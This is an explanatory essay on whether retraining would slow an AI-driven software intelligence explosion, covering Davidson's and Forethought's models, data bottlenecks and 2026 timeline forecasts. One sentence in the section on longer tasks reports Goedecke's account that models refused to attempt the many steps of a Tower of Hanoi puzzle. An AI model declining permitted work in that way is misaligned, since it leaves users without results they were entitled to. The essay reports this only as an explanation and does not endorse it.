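If AI systems did most AI research, they might find improvements much faster than a laboratory could train models that use them. Many of those improvements would be worth little until the next training run finished, so the length of a run could limit the pace of progress. Tom Davidson examined this problem in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note. In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves AI software, the better software speeds up its research, and progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed stock of chips. Davidson concluded that the need to retrain would slow such an explosion but wouldn't stop it.

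### Spending efficiency on speed or capability

A laboratory that doubles its training efficiency can train for the usual three months on the same chips, which gives it twice the effective compute and a more capable model. Or it can train a model as good as the last one in half the time.

Davidson assumed that each generation takes two steps, one after the other: researchers improve the software, then the laboratory trains a new model. Doubling the overall pace means halving both. Better software also makes the AI systems better researchers, so by Davidson's median estimate the software step takes half as long after five doublings of software. Training still takes as long as before, because the laboratory has spent those five doublings on more capable models. It needs a sixth to halve the training time. Suppose a laboratory starts with nine months of software work and three of training:

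| | Improving software | Training | Whole cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 9 months | 3 months | 12 months |
| After five doublings, all spent on capability | 4.5 months | 3 months | 7.5 months |
| After a sixth doubling, spent on speed | 4.5 months | 1.5 months | 6 months |

Without the sixth doubling, the pace rises by a factor of only 1.6. If the laboratory never shortened its training runs, the cycle would never fall below three months, so by Amdahl's law the pace could at most quadruple, however fast the research became. If the laboratory keeps using one doubling in six to shorten its runs, the pace can keep rising, but the acceleration takes about 20% longer.

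The same rule has a larger effect in more explosive scenarios. If software has to double ten times before the pace doubles, one extra doubling adds 10% to the number required, compared with 100% if software has to double only once.

### Where the five doublings come from

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a follow-up from Forethought, explains the figure. It depends mostly on a number called r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. Each doubling of software then changes the pace of progress as follows:

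*doublings of pace = p × (1 − 1/r)*

Here p measures how much extra researchers help when they work in parallel. Forethought's median is 0.3, so doubling the number of researchers makes software progress about 23% faster. If r is 2.5, the pace of progress goes through 0.18 doublings each time software doubles, so it doubles about every 5.6 software doublings, which Forethought rounds to five.

But 2.5 is close to the median only among cases in which progress accelerates. Across all cases the median is 1.2, and at that value software has to double 20 times before the pace doubles. Forethought gives about a 40% chance that r is below 1, in which case progress slows down after the initial boost from automation.

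The estimate of 1.2 rests on several guesses. Forethought started from computer vision, where training efficiency had doubled about 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. It raised this to 2.8 because better training also makes models more capable, and to about 4 to include post-training. It then cut the figure to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer find easy improvements by moving to larger hardware. The last cut, to 1.2, allows for ideas getting harder to find by 2030.

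Forethought also simulated the explosion many times with different values, with and without retraining. The chance of fitting at least three years of progress into one was 57% with retraining and 56% without it. For ten years of progress, the chances were 19% and 17%. Retraining can help slightly because the rule also works in reverse. When progress slows, a laboratory can lengthen its training runs and use the extra time to make better models. But this simulation used the same extra-doubling rule, so it can't show whether the rule is right.

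### Why the spreadsheet gives a longer delay

Davidson also built a simple spreadsheet model, with much less reassuring results. It begins when a laboratory has just spent 100 days and 10^29 operations training an AI that can do all of its research. The laboratory then uses half of its chips to find better algorithms and half for further training. Software initially progresses about ten times as fast as it did in early 2025.

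The model calculates how long capabilities would take to reach infinity. Real systems would reach some limit first, but this time is useful for comparing delays. The last column below applies the extra-doubling rule to the same cases. In this kind of model, the total time is proportional to the number of doublings needed, so needing four doublings instead of three makes it a third longer.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, 100-day first run | Retraining, 30-day first run | Extra-doubling rule |
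|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months | 9.9 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months | 6.7 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | – | 4.5 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months | 2.2 months |

Davidson highlighted the second row, where retraining after a 100-day run lengthens the explosion from 5 months to 16. In the first row, which is closer to Davidson's median of five doublings, the explosion takes more than two years.

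The two methods give different results mainly because they start from different situations. The extra-doubling rule assumes that laboratories shorten their training runs gradually as software progress speeds up, so a 100-day run would have shrunk to about 10 days by the time software progressed ten times as fast. In the spreadsheet, research is already ten times as fast but the run still takes 100 days.

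That long first run is hard to improve on quickly. After 60 days of further work, each new training operation is worth four of the original ones, but total effective compute has risen by only 60% because the new training is small compared with the 100 days before it. The total doesn't reach 13 times its starting value until day 200. A 30-day first run is easier to surpass, so the delay is shorter.

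Sharing chips between training and research probably adds to the delay. If half of them go to training, research begins at about half speed, which alone would turn 5 months into roughly 10, whereas the extra-doubling rule includes no such slowdown.

The spreadsheet is therefore the better guide if automation arrives suddenly, and the rule if it arrives gradually. So far it has arrived fairly gradually. Anthropic's researchers got steadily more help from AI during 2026, and the company had time to adjust its training schedule. It is unclear from what Anthropic and METR have published whether it did.

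### Training in 2026

Davidson assumed that training runs take about three months and that frontier models come out one to two years apart, so training took up between an eighth and a quarter of each cycle. At OpenAI, the gaps between models have since fallen to two or three months. Outsiders think the largest runs take longer than that, so either OpenAI's runs overlapped or they were shorter than outsiders think.

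Google may have shortened its training runs too. The Random Archivist reports in *2027* that chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors on 28 October that AI was already improving the company's training and release speed. That could mean shorter runs, or just more training in the same time.

The extra doubling takes the same effort regardless of training's share of the cycle, but a larger share makes it more urgent to shorten the runs. If a cycle consists of two months of research and one of training, a laboratory that never shortens its training runs can at most triple its pace.

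Researchers can reduce the delay by improving software while a model trains. But if software efficiency doubles every month, a model that takes three months to train will finish with algorithms only an eighth as efficient as the newest ones. The spreadsheet partly avoids this problem by letting new algorithms take effect during training. Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, built a stricter version in which each new model has to be trained from scratch.

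Davidson also assumed that chips can share the work of training efficiently, and warned that retraining could cause a much longer delay if they can't. Each update to a network starts from the result of the previous one, so extra chips can process more text within an update but can't begin the next one early. If a run needs 500,000 updates and each takes at least two seconds, it will last at least 11.6 days on any number of chips. An algorithm that needs fewer updates can shorten that run, but not one that only uses less computation for each update.

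Post-training shortens the delay. Davidson left out improvements that need no new base model, such as better prompts, better tools, fine-tuning and cheaper ways to run a model. A laboratory can use many of these almost immediately, so the 5-month figure fits them better than the 16-month one. They could matter a lot, because about half of the yearly gain in Ivanov's sample of open-weight models came without any improvement in the base model's loss. OpenAI relied on such gains for about two years, but nobody knows how long automated researchers could keep finding them on one base model.

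### Longer tasks and slower feedback

Reinforcement learning adds a delay because a model has to finish attempting a task before anyone can grade the attempt. As models improve, developers train them on longer tasks. A laboratory can run up to 1,440 consecutive rounds of attempts in a day if each attempt takes one minute, but only three if each takes eight hours. Extra chips allow more attempts in each round but don't make the round shorter. Longer attempts also use more computation for each grade.

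Patel offered a prize for the best explanation of why this hadn't slowed progress more. Sean Goedecke, in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, suggests three reasons. One is that laboratories may be getting far more out of their chips by fixing mistakes. Goedecke repeats a story that OpenAI's first GPT-4 training run added up many small values in a 16-bit number format. In that format, a program that keeps adding 1 to a total gets stuck at 2,048, because the next number it can store is 2,050. Fixing an error like that could free enough computation for much longer tasks. But a laboratory can fix each mistake only once, so if this explanation is right, the slowdown may still come.

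Goedecke also thinks progress may have slowed without people noticing, because people can easily see the mistakes of a model less intelligent than they are but struggle to tell how much more intelligent than them another model is. This may explain people's impressions, but it doesn't explain the measurements, in which Anthropic's scores rose faster in 2026 and OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster.

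The remaining explanation is that models need persistence as well as intelligence to finish a long task. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, tested models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs that takes at least 1,023 moves with ten disks. According to Goedecke, the models failed because they refused to attempt so many steps, although they could easily have written a program to solve the puzzle. Goedecke suspects that training on longer sessions taught later models to keep going, which would help explain why they became much better agents in late 2025. If persistence carries over from one kind of task to another, training on a fairly small number of long attempts could improve a model on many tasks.

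Slow experiments still delay the tasks that include them. An automated researcher can think and write code faster, but nobody can evaluate a training method it invents until a model has finished training with it.

### Collecting data from the real world

Patel, Sutskever and others argue that models need far more examples than people do. If that remains true, a laboratory might need years to collect examples of each kind of work.

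In September 2026, Forethought argued that the learning method matters more than what any one network has learned. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing itself, mastered both games. If automated researchers developed a method that learns as efficiently as people do, it would probably work outside the data centre too. AI companies could then have 1,000 people in each occupation record their screens and wear cameras for four months, which would give the AI about 300 years of experience of that job. Forethought acknowledges that many companies may refuse to share such data, but still guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of a software explosion.

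Forethought also expects data problems to slow the explosion itself. Developers now improve training data partly by paying experts to demonstrate their work, but experts can't demonstrate abilities that no human has. Models also learned today's techniques from millions of human-written explanations, which won't exist for techniques that AI invents. Forethought argues that such problems lengthen every step by a similar proportion, so progress still accelerates. For example, a 50% delay would turn steps of 12, 6 and 3 months into steps of 18, 9 and 4.5 months. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long.

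Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes sceptics who expect much longer delays. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that AI needs data to master research in the first place, and that much of what researchers know exists only in their heads. Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and explaining their work. In this scenario, a laboratory would need months of recordings to begin, its first attempt would fail, and it would need more time to learn how to use the data. Reed thinks such problems could add several years.

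Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds reinforcement-learning tasks for AI companies. McIntyre said a shortage of experts already limits this work and warned that "if you try to do it too quickly, you'll just produce slop."

Forethought partly agrees with Reed. It accepts that a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, but is more optimistic about what happens afterwards. Reed's TSMC example is more relevant to chip production than to software, which AI can improve without new factories. But the example raises a problem for Forethought's four-month plan. If companies need three four-month rounds of recording before they learn what to collect, the plan will take a year.

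The Transformer article also includes a comparison by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor between AlphaZero, which mastered chess in four hours, and self-driving cars, which have taken decades because safety limits how quickly their developers can learn from each attempt. Such limits are a good reason to expect delays in medicine or transport, but a weaker one in AI research, where a failed experiment usually wastes only time and computation.

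*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) gives a further reason to think that automated researchers could improve their own data. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and better synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. The study covers only pretraining, so it doesn't answer McIntyre's point about reinforcement learning.

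### What forecasters now expect

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the AI Futures Project's forecasts had become only slightly shorter. Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They roughly mean an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

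METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that AI had made the company's progress 1.7 times as fast, and used several methods to estimate what would follow:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
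| Extend the growing effect of each ECI point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of their productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Use a simple model by Davidson, assuming a software explosion | During 2027 |
| Keep only the project's own simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates means less than it seems to, because several of the methods rely on the same few measurements from Anthropic. METR considered the employees' estimates very weak evidence. The February date comes from keeping only the simulations that match a speed-up this large by November, but even the project's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that below 4%. Selecting those simulations doesn't fix whatever made the model so wrong, and Lifland and colleagues say they haven't reached firm conclusions about what that was. The date also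 moves later if they require the simulations to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), even people who worry about extreme risks from AI mostly expect them in a few years rather than a few months.

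Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, computation or data over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion because its understanding had changed several times during the investigation. Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, before changing position in November, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

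Much of the argument rests on mathematics, where AI struggled with school competitions in 2024 but solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. It did this without showing much ability to ask important new questions. Patel argues that AI research needs that ability even less, because a laboratory mainly wants to know whether a new training method works, while mathematicians also want to understand why a result is true. But running a training experiment takes longer than checking a proof, so AI could be as good at AI research as it is at mathematics and still progress more slowly there.

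In 2025, Nathan Lambert had made a broader case for slow progress in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*. Lambert argued that AI research is messy and depends on examining data, building intuition and taking expensive gambles. Agents can run many trials to improve a narrow score, but Lambert doubted that this would lead them to ideas as important as GPT-3 or o1. Lambert also expected each further gain from scaling to cost more, and thought laboratories were unlikely to give scarce chips to AI agents doing research.

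Lambert wrote that the loss was no longer what limited progress, but OpenAI then attributed major advances in 2026 to a lower loss. Lambert also expected no obvious acceleration, but METR found one at Anthropic. The doubts about research judgement have held up better, since in mid-2026 agents were still abandoning promising research ideas too early. Lambert also proposed a useful test. If research were strongly feeding back into itself, companies would move chips from serving customers to research, because the research would bring in more revenue later.

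Erdil expects a slower transition than Patel or the AI Futures Project does. Patel (2026) published a November discussion between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance of such an explosion above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

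Erdil traced the disagreement to one assumption, that AI can keep improving itself very far with a fixed amount of computation and roughly fixed real-world data. Kokotajlo thinks it probably can, and expects weaknesses such as the need for so much data to disappear fairly quickly once AI does all the research. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to justify much confidence in that.

In Forethought's formula, they disagree mainly about r and how long it stays above 1. Economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated a model of AI research and found that ideas are probably getting harder to find, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* This lowers r, but progress can still accelerate as long as the AIs doing the research improve enough to outweigh the growing difficulty.

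Limits on computation could lower r further. Forethought suggests that algorithms might improve only half as fast if training computation stopped growing, because some work well only at larger scale. It thinks it very plausible that this slowdown alone could prevent a software explosion, no matter how short training runs became.
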